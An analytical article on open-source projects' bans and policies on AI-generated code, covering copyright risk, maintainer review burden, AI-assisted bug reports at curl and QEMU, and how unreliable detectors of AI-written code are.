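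Famous lyrics are much easier for a model to memorise than a disk driver because they appear on many web pages. The Munich decisions are still relevant to code, because the court rejected OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT merely strings likely words together. But the court was deciding whether AI companies are liable, and it did not say that someone who innocently receives a copy may publish it under an MIT licence.

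### Does training taint everything?

If every output were a derivative work of the training data, no open-source project could safely accept model-written code, because no single licence could satisfy all the copyright owners. Checking the output for copied code wouldn't help.

US courts have given this theory little support. In November 2023 the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* dismissed a claim that all output from Meta's LLM infringed the copyright in the books used to train it, because the authors had not alleged that the output resembled their books. A derivative work has to include something protected from the original. The theory therefore seems the weakest of the three worries, although no appeals court has rejected it for code.

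Judges disagree about a separate question, whether companies may train on protected works without permission. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* cited divergent rulings when they asked for permission to appeal a later decision that Meta's training was fair use. The Third Circuit, another US appeals court, has ruled against a legal research startup in a dispute over Westlaw's content. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

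The Munich court expected the Court of Justice of the European Union to clarify the position on training in *Like Company v. Google*, a case about a chatbot's use of news articles, but that may not happen. On 3 November 2026, the EU court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that it decline to answer the two questions about training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the articles in question. In case the judges disagreed, Szpunar also analysed training and concluded that it involves reproducing protected works (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the court.

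Even a ruling that training is unlawful would not by itself make a model's output infringing. The copyright owners of the training code could claim damages from the AI company, but to claim that a particular function in NetBSD infringed their copyright, they would probably still have to show that it contained material from their code.

### Code that nobody owns

The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that copyright protects only what a human has created. Prompts alone do not normally make the user an author, because the user has too little control over the result. A person who edits or arranges the output can own those contributions if they are creative enough, which the office decides case by case. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author, ruling against Stephen Thaler, who had named a machine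 as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

Thaler claimed that a machine was the sole author, so the court did not have to decide how much a human must contribute for a work to be copyrighted. A contributor who has an LLM write 150 lines of C and corrects 30 of them might own the corrections, the overall design or nothing. The answer may differ outside the United States.

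The worry that nobody owns generated code is almost the opposite of the worry about copying, because a project may legally include code that nobody owns. Red Hat's *AI-assisted development and open source* points out that source files already mix protected and unprotected material, and that a licence applies only to the protected parts. Red Hat would leave existing licence notices alone. It says a copyright notice may be inappropriate on an entirely generated file until people have added enough of their own work.

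Losing copyright protection matters more to the copyleft projects. The GPL is enforceable only through copyright, so if QEMU accepted a device model that nobody owned, a company could put that file into a closed product and ignore the GPL. NetBSD and Haiku would lose little, since their licences allow closed products anyway.

### Red Hat's case, and two replies

Red Hat employs several QEMU maintainers, and a later proposal to relax QEMU's ban drew on its legal view. The company acknowledges that LLMs can sometimes emit substantial excerpts of their training data, and says that frequent copying would be a good reason to avoid them. But it has seen no credible evidence that widely used tools do this systematically. It argues that when early claims about Copilot did hold up, people had typically coaxed the tool into reproducing known code. It recommends that contributors disclose substantial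 use of AI, review the output and turn on any feature that detects matches with existing code.

On this basis, Red Hat considers AI-assisted code compatible with the DCO. It argues that nobody has ever read the DCO as requiring every line to be a human's creative expression, and that contributors have always signed off on routine code that copyright doesn't protect. In its view, the DCO is about responsibility. Contributors must believe they have the right to submit the work, and maintainers may expect them to have taken some care. Red Hat adds that companies' past fears of "laundered" code, which people had copied and submitted under false terms, proved unfounded.

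The evidence supports Red Hat's claim that copying is uncommon. It gives less support to the idea that copying happens only when users try to elicit it, since Colombo and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a plain description of each method. But they asked for methods that already existed, and would presumably have found fewer matches for new ones.

Red Hat's reading of the DCO is persuasive about code that nobody owns, but it doesn't fully answer the worry that someone else owns the code. QEMU's developers had objected that contributors have no basis for certifying what an LLM may have copied. Red Hat relies on review and matching tools to provide that basis, so its argument depends on how well they detect copying. The comparison with laundered code is also imperfect, because people who submit stolen code usually know it's stolen, while an honest LLM user wouldn't know that the output was copied.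 A lack of lawsuits might also mean that owners rarely discovered the copies.

Critics can reply that a risk acceptable to Red Hat may not be acceptable to volunteers. Red Hat has lawyers to assess a complaint and money to settle it, and openly acknowledges a commercial interest in the success of AI. Haiku is supported by a small non-profit, and even a baseless demand could take up months of its developers' time. NetBSD's developers have promised to cover the Foundation's losses if they negligently commit tainted code.

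The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) calls AI-generated code potentially non-transparent third-party content, which is close to the view behind NetBSD's presumption. It advises companies to manage the risk through organisational and technical controls rather than avoid the tools. A company can hire people to run these controls, but in a volunteer project the maintainers would have to do it.

The other reply is that copied code becomes harder to remove once other people have built on it. A Haiku contributor gave this as a reason for checking code when it arrives. If QEMU merged a copied function in 2026 and found out in 2031, somebody would have to write a replacement without consulting the copy, and correct every release that the project still maintained. Such a repair is possible, though. NetBSD removed disputed Unix files in the 1990s, and the project continued.

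### Filters and indemnities

Vendors offer filters that reduce copying and indemnities that cover its cost. GitHub Copilot has an optional filter that checks suggestions of about 150 characters or more, along with the surrounding code, against public code on GitHub and hides any that match. It has also offered to show the matching repositories and their licences, which would let a contributor restore a missing notice.

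A filter helps everyone who later receives the code, including the project. But it misses much the same things as the web searches that PulkoMandy suggested to Haiku's contributors. In the study by Meeus and colleagues, textual comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that their behavioural test flagged for the largest model. Most of those were probably too different in wording to infringe, but some may have kept a protected structure. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that searches the whole web for the likely origin and licence of generated code. It does not need access to the training data, but it cannot find unpublished code. That gap may grow because, according to Meeus and colleagues, model developers increasingly train on users' coding sessions.

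An indemnity is a promise to pay somebody else's legal losses. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend paying commercial customers of its Copilot products, including GitHub Copilot, against lawsuits over the output, provided they kept the products' safeguards switched on. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises to business customers.

These promises protect the customer, not the project. If a bank's employee uses Copilot to write a patch for QEMU, the vendor may defend the bank. QEMU's other contributors, and the cloud companies that run QEMU, have no contract with the vendor and would have to defend themselves. A volunteer with a free or personal subscription may have no protection either. Even a valid indemnity provides only money and legal defence, so somebody would still have to replace the code.

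### An estimate for Haiku

Rough numbers show why reasonable people disagree about this risk. Suppose Haiku accepted 200 LLM-written functions of at least ten lines every year for five years, 1,000 in all, and made these assumptions:

1. Close matches with copyleft code are as common as in the GPT-4 study, at 1.48%.
2. Half of the matches contain enough creative choice for copyright to protect them, and their licences all conflict with Haiku's.
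3. One in 500 protected copies ever leads to a complaint.

The first assumption is probably pessimistic, because it treats every function as if a popular project already contained it. There is no good data for the other two, which are guesses. The expected number of protected copies is 1,000 × 0.0148 × 0.5 = 7.4, and the expected number of complaints is 7.4 ÷ 500, or about 0.015. Other measured rates give different results:

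| Source of the match rate | Match rate | Protected copies after five years | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, lowest near-verbatim rate | 0.3% | 1.5 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4, given only a description | 1.48% | 7.4 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4, given the rest of a copyleft class | 9.73% | 48.7 | 0.097 |

In the middle case, Haiku would almost certainly distribute some infringing code, but would have only about a 1.5% chance of ever receiving a complaint. Red Hat's view that the risk is manageable fits the small chance of a complaint. Someone who thinks the MIT notice on every file should be true will care more about the seven copies, even if the copyright owners never find them.

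The estimate leaves out how often human contributors copy code, which neither Red Hat nor the projects have measured. If people copied seven protected functions in every thousand, a ban on LLM output would do little to reduce the share of copied code in Haiku. Human copies might still be easier to deal with, because the contributors could say where the code came from. If Haiku found one copied LLM function, it would have nobody to ask and might have to check the other 999. It could do that only if someone had recorded which functions came from an LLM.

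## What do AI-generated contributions cost and give maintainers?

Even if all 1,000 of those functions were original, somebody at Haiku would have to read them. OBS Studio's developers give this work as a reason for their rule, and it also came up at QEMU and Haiku. There is far more evidence now about how much of a burden it is than there was when any of the four rules appeared.

### Cheap to write, slow to review

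A contributor can tell a coding agent to find and fix a bug, and may have several hundred lines of code within minutes. The maintainer then has to find out whether the bug exists, whether the patch removes its cause or only hides a symptom, and what else depends on the old behaviour. The agent usually supplies a long explanation, which the maintainer also has to check.

A patch used to be some evidence of its author's commitment. Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the database query engine Apache DataFusion, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project's maintainers felt they owed contributors a review because learning the program well enough to change it took real effort. This stopped working in 2026, as DataFusion's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. The project's automated tests fell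 so far behind that on some days they took more than seven hours to start.

A flood like this can hurt a project even if it contains more good patches than before. In a hypothetical example, a maintainer has time to review 20 patches a week. At first 20 arrive each week, 12 of them good, and the project merges those 12. Later 80 arrive each week, 24 of them good. If the maintainer can't tell which are good without reading them, 20 reviews will turn up about six, half as many as before, even though twice as many good patches arrived.

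The maintainer can do better by reading the work of known contributors first. Many do, according to a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers described in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). Honest newcomers then wait longer. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) explains that Lamb used to put new contributors first, because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment. Now review comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, and Lamb doubts that either side learns much from them. Lamb plans to concentrate on people who use the software.

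The survey's respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming changes were low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers named burnout as their main worry. The question combined low-quality and AI-generated changes, so the answers don't show how much of the AI-generated code was low quality.

Even a successful review can take many rounds. One DataFusion patch began with more than 1,200 changed lines and had 191 when the maintainers merged it. In another case, Lamb repeatedly asked the author to read the generated comments and restate them in their own words, which cut the patch from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. DataFusion's users got better code only because a maintainer kept refusing the earlier versions.

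Companies have also run into a review bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company through 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI, and after ten months they nearly had. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, so the extra code does not seem to have been worse, at least in the short run.

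A volunteer project would probably fare worse than this company, which employed both the people who wrote its code and those who reviewed it. The company's output also grew mostly in repositories created since 2022 and barely in older ones, and QEMU and NetBSD are both decades old.

### QEMU's bug tracker in 2026

QEMU's heaviest load came from bug reports, which its ban on AI-generated patches doesn't cover. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes a sharp rise in reports from about March 2026, when LLMs seem to have become much better at diagnosing security faults. The project's statistics leave out several otherwise inactive accounts that suddenly filled the tracker with "slop" (low-value AI output). One reporter filed a record 120 issues within a few minutes, and all of them seemed valid.

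As models improved, the reports became more plausible and harder to sort. QEMU's developers had to debate how much effort each deserved, because some reports might describe real faults.

The newer reports usually contain a test case and an exact command line, which QEMU had long asked reporters to provide. But they often add a long analysis of the cause, of widely varying quality. Bennée's example is a report of nearly 4,000 words about migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one computer to another. It takes a developer a while to work out from the report that the receiving copy of QEMU may abort if somebody tampers with the data on the way. Bennée found it hard to tell whether this was critical and thought a migration expert would probably have to decide. The expert would need a quarter of an hour to read the report before testing anything.

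QEMU's security reports used to go to an email address that a volunteer handled. This became unsustainable as the number of reports grew, so in June 2026 QEMU moved them to the ordinary bug tracker, where reporters mark them as confidential and more project members can share the work. QEMU promises no particular response time in its *Security Process*. In the same month, Berrangé also proposed in *gitlab* a note for the bug template that would require reporters to disclose any LLM or other automated tool they used and to validate their findings fully before submitting them.

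Sharing the work helps only where someone is available to do it. About two thirds of QEMU's code has maintainers, many of them in paid jobs, who can review patches and sort bugs. Nearly half of the open confidential issues concern the rest of the code, which is neglected, and Bennée doubts that anyone will look at them. Some of these issues may not matter much. QEMU makes no security promises about TCG, the component that translates code written for another kind of processor, because TCG was never designed to be secure.

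Bennée doesn't want people to stop using LLMs for bug reports. QEMU allows them in the tracker, because they obviously help to find problems, and its developers have been trying them out for sorting incoming bugs and passing them to the right person. Bennée asks reporters to:

- concentrate on parts of QEMU that they use themselves;
- say openly that they used an LLM, check its text and cut the speculation;
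- have the agent rewrite any elaborate test to fit QEMU's existing test framework;
- propose a patch, which is often clearer than the explanation.

The last request seems to conflict with QEMU's policy. Bennée warns that if the patch turns into a huge redesign, the LLM may have misunderstood the program, which suggests that the agent would draft the patch. Under the 2025 rule, the reporter would have to write it by hand.

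NetBSD seems to have been under less pressure, since Martin Husemann still found its rate of bug reports manageable in June.

### curl's reports, from invented to real

The best figures on AI-assisted bug reports come from Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl. In the spring of 2026, he wrote in *The pressure* that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day.

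Before 2025, curl's developers confirmed more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%, as people sent in faults that an LLM had made up. curl had been paying rewards for real vulnerabilities, and Stenberg suspected that the money attracted the false ones. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. From March the reports improved abruptly, and by April the confirmed share was back at 15–16%, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Volume had doubled again in the meantime. If curl had received 100 reports in 2024, the later years would look roughly like this:

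| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 2025 | 200 | Fewer than 10 | More than 190 |
| Spring 2026, as a yearly rate | 400 | 60 | 340 |

In 2025, AI mostly wasted the developers' time. In 2026, they were confirming about four times as many vulnerabilities as in 2024, but they also had to read four times as many other reports, many of which described real bugs that posed no danger.

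Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, told a technical conference in October that each report takes hours or even days of work. A good report takes longer than a bad one because nobody can dismiss it at a glance. Stenberg also showed an estimate from the security firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assessing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan, before any fixes. The firm sells security tools, so it has an interest in such comparisons, but half an hour is less than curl's developers spend on each report.

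curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to give its developers a rest, a break announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In October about ten new ones arrived every day for a week, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, complained.

When some users advised the curl project to ignore anything made with AI, Stenberg (2026) replied in *ignore the slop* that this was impossible. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent, and they were typically accurate, though far too long. Ignoring a real vulnerability because AI helped find it would leave curl's users exposed.

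In November, curl tried an Anthropic service that scans participating open-source projects. The service reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the developers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last was backwards, and the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it described. A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read the report and work out the fix.

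Of the 45 findings, 41 identified something wrong in curl, but most of these were theoretical problems that no user had reported. About two weeks later, 11 were still waiting for a fix. Stenberg thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

### How often maintainers accept AI-written patches

Researchers can now study agents' pull requests in bulk, with 932,791 in the AIDev dataset alone, according to *VeeReview* (2026). The share that maintainers merge varies widely. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study of Claude Code, *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) compares five agents, and *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers fixes meant to make programs faster. The share is lowest in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and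 Vanderose, 2026), which selected pull requests because maintainers had labelled them as slop.

| Pull requests | Share merged | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 567 made with Claude Code, in 157 projects | 83.8% | *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* |
| OpenAI's Codex, average over types of task | 83% | *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* |
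| GitHub Copilot, average over types of task | 45% | *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* |
| Speed fixes, in projects that had merged over 90% of earlier agent pull requests | 84% | *Merged, Not Measured* |
| Speed fixes, in projects that had merged at most 40% of them | 33% | *Merged, Not Measured* |
| 1,786 that maintainers had labelled as slop | 0.6% | Raskin and colleagues |

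These rates depend on much more than the quality of the code. In the two rows on speed fixes, projects that had welcomed agents before accepted the same kind of work at two and a half times the rate. Developers who use Claude Code in projects they know will also have more success than strangers, and can repair what the agent got wrong. Maintainers merged just over half of the accepted Claude Code pull requests without changes.

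*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) sums up research in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones from the same popular repositories. They also merged Claude Code's work less often than handwritten work by the same people in the same projects, so the difference can't be because only beginners use agents. Larger changes did worse, and many of the rejected pull requests had failed tests or duplicated somebody else's work. Many had stalled because reviewers abandoned them.

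AI slop burdens projects unevenly. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories and found pull requests labelled as slop in only 76. Two of those repositories, the machine-learning library Transformers and the Python tool Click, accounted for about 42% of the labelled pull requests. The monthly number rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to a peak of 342 in May 2026. These figures exclude bad pull requests that projects close without labelling, so the true number must be higher.

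Maintainers closed half of the unmerged slop within about six hours, usually after at most one comment, and the typical pull request changed 37 lines. Obvious slop may therefore take maintainers little time per item. The plausible patches that Lamb describes probably take longer because they need several rounds of questions.

A patch can pass a project's tests and still be unacceptable to its maintainers. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from 2024 and 2025 agents and had all passed an automated grader. The maintainers would have refused roughly half, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of human patches that their projects had merged years before. Some AI patches broke other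 code or failed to solve the problem, while others were only badly written.

The agents had a single attempt, without the chance to answer criticism that human contributors normally get. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. A similar test today would probably produce a better result, but nobody has published one for operating systems or emulators written in C.

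### Does AI save experienced developers time?

AI could also save maintainers time on their own work, but it slowed experienced open-source developers down in a randomised trial in early 2025. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had 16 developers list tasks in projects they knew well, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

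METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened their tasks by 18%. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4%. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the margins of error run from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new recruits.

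The second trial probably understates the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part. METR therefore thinks that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Other results are just as mixed. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists field studies with results ranging from no effect to 40% more merged pull requests. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research and counted 187 measures of productivity, of which a typical study used about five. They concluded that AI can help, but that no simple answer holds for every setting.

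Respondents to the Linux Foundation survey said that AI roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40%. Such self-reports are poor evidence, because developers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. If a contributor does work twice as fast, they can also send a project twice as many patches to review.

### What maintainers gain

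The clearest benefit is finding bugs. Over about a year, engineers at the security company Aisle used its AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities that curl then published. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, says no other group or person has found as many in curl. Aisle's staff also checked the findings and contributed several dozen code changes, doing some of the work that other reporters leave to the maintainers.

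A developer of the network program HAProxy, commenting on one of Stenberg's posts, said that some of the bugs AI found there were more than ten years old and harmless so far, but that a new feature might have made them exploitable. The developers fixed them early, hoping to avoid rushed releases later. Bennée has a similar hope for QEMU. Earlier tools, such as static analysers and fuzzers (which feed a program random input), also caused a wave of reports at first, and Bennée expects better software once the present wave has passed.

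AI has also led some users to send patches instead of bug reports. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for terminal programs, involve AI. Users used to send bug reports, which de Icaza fixed when there was time, but many now send a fix. These fixes often need more work, but they show that a real user had the problem and give the maintainer somewhere to start.

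de Icaza has two AI systems review each patch before reading it line by line. They regularly find design faults and rare side effects that would take hours to trace by hand, and de Icaza pays for them so that contributors don't have to. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey also use AI to help vet contributions, mostly to summarise a change or look for logic errors. It can't replace their own judgement, though. Lamb has noticed maintainers approving pull requests seemingly because an agent had approved them, and now looks through approved changes again before they go in.

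Language help is a smaller benefit, but it matters in projects with contributors from many countries. De Icaza, who is Mexican, used an AI tool to correct the English of the article, and Philippe Mathieu-Daudé wanted the same help with QEMU's documentation. Maintainers have less to decipher when an LLM shortens and corrects what somebody has written, but a message written entirely by an LLM is more likely to resemble the 4,000-word report.

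Support for neglected hardware, such as the old Macs that omgmonsters' port of Haiku runs on, may benefit most from AI-generated contributions, but it also has the fewest reviewers. An LLM can find a fault in QEMU's model of an obscure circuit board as easily as in its network code, but perhaps nobody on the project knows the board well enough to judge the fix. omgmonsters avoided this problem by maintaining the port separately, so none of the work fell to Haiku's developers.

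Bans can also hurt projects by turning away good work. De Icaza's team had made between 60 and 80 improvements to its own copy of Godot, a program for making games. As a trial, de Icaza offered the project one small bug fix that the team had already tested in production, and disclosed the use of AI. The project rejected it under its AI rules. The team can easily maintain its own copy with AI, so it keeps the improvements there, and other Godot users don't get them.

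### A judgement from 2023

In February 2023, OBS Studio's developers warned about AI-generated code that looked plausible but was wrong. Such code has since become much less common. De Icaza saw AI fixes go from plainly wrong to roughly right within about a year. At curl, invented functions and faked crashes have almost disappeared from reports since the spring.

Other faults have lasted longer. In December 2026, Lamb still saw a lot of AI-generated code that was correct but solved the wrong problem, or one that nobody had. Lamb adds that people make these mistakes too. Such mistakes are harder to catch than a call to a nonexistent function, because the code compiles and may pass every test. An OBS maintainer, for example, would have to ask why a streamer needs a new filter, and a contributor who has only passed on a chatbot's work may not know.

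The developers' description of typical AI code is therefore out of date, but their complaint about lost time still holds. The time a patch takes depends heavily on whether its author can answer questions about it and how many other patches are waiting. DataFusion now allows contributors without write access three open pull requests at a time, and curl allows two, whether or not the contributor uses AI. Someone who sends curl one AI-written fix and can explain it stays within the limit, while someone who sends ten careless handwritten fixes at once exceeds it. OBS Studio's AI policy would forbid the AI-written fix and wouldn't apply to the handwritten ones.

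## Can a project enforce such a ban?

To apply OBS Studio's rule to those fixes, a maintainer would need a way to detect which ones an AI wrote, enough proof to act on a suspicion, and a sanction. This is easy when a contributor admits to using an LLM, so the hard cases are contributors who don't disclose it.

### How well software detects AI-written code

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, adapted a small code model in two ways, once by training it on files that LLMs had written and once on files by people. For each token of a new file, they compare the probabilities that the two versions give it:

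score = log(probability from the AI-trained version) − log(probability from the human-trained version)

If the first version gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A high average suggests that an LLM wrote at least part of the file. A short generated passage can have too little effect on the average to be detected, so the researchers added a second step that examines the file in blocks of eight lines.

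They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written test files. At that setting it found 48% of the files that involved AI, but the rate depended heavily on how the AI had been used:

| What the LLM did | Files flagged |
|---|---|
| Wrote the whole file from a description | 74–83% |
| Rewrote a person's file in full | 66% |
| Reorganised a person's file in place | 31% |
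| Finished a file that a person had begun | 26% |
| Filled gaps inside a person's file | 11% |

Contributors to an old project mostly change existing files, so the last three rows matter most for QEMU and NetBSD. Six older statistical methods, which need no training on examples, flagged less than 1% of the AI files at the same setting.

The detector also made few mistakes on ordinary human code, wrongly flagging 0.7% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. The rate was higher, at 1.5%, for C, the main language of QEMU and NetBSD. But Xu and colleagues consider their results an upper bound on what a detector would achieve in real use. The detector is also easy to evade. When they removed the comments from the files, the share of AI files that a simpler version found fell from 47% to 21%.

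Other detectors are less stable. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), lowering the threshold of the detector DetectCodeGPT by 20% made it label over 90% of the code in every repository as probably AI-written. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, found that DetectCodeGPT and another dedicated detector called almost everything AI-written, including the human-written programs. General-purpose LLMs varied widely when Djire asked them who had written a program. GPT-5-mini was right 76–96% of the time, depending on which tool had generated the code, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 33–71%. Djire's test had just 18 human-written programs and used old code generators, so it shows that detectors can fail badly but not how often they do.

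### A thousand patches

Most patches to a project with a ban may well follow the rule, so even a false-alarm rate of 1% can make a noticeable share of accusations wrong. Suppose a project receives 1,000 patches a year, each changing one file, and runs the detector on all of them. If 100 of the patches break the rule and the detector finds 48% of those, it correctly flags 48. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 900, which is 9. About 84% of the accusations are then correct, and the detector misses 52 forbidden patches.

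The accusations become less reliable if fewer people break the rule or if the LLM wrote only a small part of each file. The detector found only 11% of the files in which the LLM wrote less than a fifth.

| Patches that break the rule | Share the detector finds | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 48 | 9 | 84% |
| 100 | 11% | 11 | 9 | 56% |
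| 20 | 48% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 11% | 2 | 10 | 19% |

Nobody knows which row describes QEMU or Haiku, because the number of hidden violations is what each project is trying to find out. Real patches would also produce more false alarms, since many change several files. If each file has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, an honest patch to three files has about a 3% chance. The risk also grows with the number of patches a contributor sends. Someone who sends 50 honest one-file patches a year has about a 40% chance of at least one false accusation.

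A flag could therefore justify asking a contributor a question, but hardly banning them from the project. The detector also can't show which lines are the problem, because it wrongly marked about 10% of the eight-line blocks in the old human-written files. The contributor can't easily disprove the accusation either, because someone can explain every line of a patch without having written it.

### Bevy's abandoned ban

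Bevy, an open-source game engine, tried to enforce a full ban without a detector. Project member james7132 (2025) proposed it in August 2025, citing the growing number of burdensome submissions and the unsettled law. The ban's text, titled *AI Policy*, covered code and game assets and exempted only trivial completions, such as renaming a variable, because nobody could detect them.

Volunteers who sorted incoming pull requests were to flag any they suspected of breaking the ban, and a maintainer would then decide whether to close them. The signs to look for were long-winded descriptions, contradictions, and misunderstandings of what the code did, though according to the text, all of these occur in human work too. The project could refuse all future contributions from people who repeatedly submitted mostly AI-generated work, and could remove any of their existing code that seemed suspect.

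One commenter on the proposal thought that substantial LLM code had probably already entered Bevy, and that the project could practically do no more than make a good-faith attempt to forbid it. A reviewer, by contrast, praised an early draft for not encouraging people to police what they couldn't detect.

Bevy's maintainers replaced their ban with an *AI Policy*, which says they could not enforce the ban fairly or reliably. New contributors who admitted using AI and sent bad code were easy to deal with, but nobody could prove whether other submissions were AI-generated. Reviewers had to choose between accusing someone on thin evidence and accepting a denial they couldn't check. A mistake in either direction hurt the community, and the maintainers found the work exhausting. The ban also didn't save them time, which had been one of its purposes.

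Bevy's maintainers concluded that they were punishing "disclosure, not use", because contributors who disclosed using an LLM had their patches rejected, while those who didn't disclose it probably got theirs merged. Bevy's experience supports Bonzini's similar argument against QEMU's total ban, although it is the maintainers' own account and includes no count of disputed cases.

Some failures happened simply because newcomers had not seen the policy. After one pull request got through at Bevy, a contributor gave this as the reason for adding links to the policy in the project's *CONTRIBUTING.md*.

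Bevy now tolerates careful use of AI for some code. Contributors must disclose it and understand every line they submit, and reviewers may refuse to look at AI-assisted work. The project still forbids AI-generated images, sounds and documentation, so it still has the problem of detecting them. Contributors can still hide their use of an LLM, but they have less reason to, because admitting it no longer means automatic rejection. To make admission safer, Bevy treats unconstructive attacks on people who disclose AI use as misconduct.

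NetBSD is less exposed to this problem than Bevy was, because its developers are a closed group and deal mostly with colleagues. QEMU, Haiku and OBS Studio take patches from anyone, as Bevy does.

### What an unenforceable rule can still do

Open-source projects already have rules they cannot police. A participant in *Will AI ever be used in Haiku?* conceded that people could sneak LLM code into Haiku, but said they could do the same with GPL code or proprietary BeOS code. Haiku forbids both, which deters people and gives the project grounds to act when it finds a violation. In the FreeBSD forum thread *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?*, a supporter of bans asked whether anyone could name one that stops everybody.

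The project behind the programming language Rust openly accepts this limit in its policy. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, writes that parts of the policy are unenforceable and that "This is not a bug." The aim is a clear line, so that moderators can judge what somebody did without first working out why. Authors must disclose LLM-generated content, and reviewers don't have to determine whether an LLM wrote a patch. A reviewer who doubts an author's denial reports the case privately to the moderators, and must not accuse anyone on the basis of style. If a pull request breaks the policy, reviewers may close it without further discussion and point to the published rule.

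This approach spares reviewers much of what wore out Bevy's reviewers. But Rust accepts some non-critical changes written with an LLM if the author has arranged them in advance, tested them well and disclosed the LLM's role. Contributors who admit using an LLM can therefore still get a patch merged, whereas under QEMU's 2025 rule that admission normally led to rejection.

There is some evidence that bans deter people. omgmonsters and the South Korean engineer who got Haiku running on an old PC both held back their work out of respect for Haiku's rule. But both were open about using AI. The contributors a project most needs to keep out are careless people who don't read the rules and dishonest people who ignore them, and a ban doesn't stop them from sending patches.

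A ban can also deter people from submitting work it allows. According to a participant in *The ongoing genAI debate, vol. 1*, many people on the forum believe Haiku's developers would reject anything from a known LLM user, so they never consider writing a patch by hand. The participant thought this belief was wrong and cited a change submitted by dcbeckman as a counterexample.

A rule also makes the contributor who signs more responsible for the code. That person can't claim to have misunderstood and, at NetBSD, may have to cover the losses. But the rule doesn't make copied code lawful to distribute. If the copyright owner complains, the project still has to remove the code, and the contributor may not have the money to cover the damage.

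Projects need less proof if the sanction is mild. QEMU's maintainers may decline a patch on suspicion alone, so a mistake loses an honest contributor one patch, while OBS Studio would need much better evidence to carry out its threat to ban someone from the whole project. It is unclear how often any of the four projects has refused or removed a patch because an LLM wrote it. Such refusals may be hard to identify, since a reviewer who suspects LLM use can usually cite an ordinary fault or simply not reply. The OBS forum's moderators did not need proof when they removed streamn-dad's two plugins, because the author agreed with the decision.

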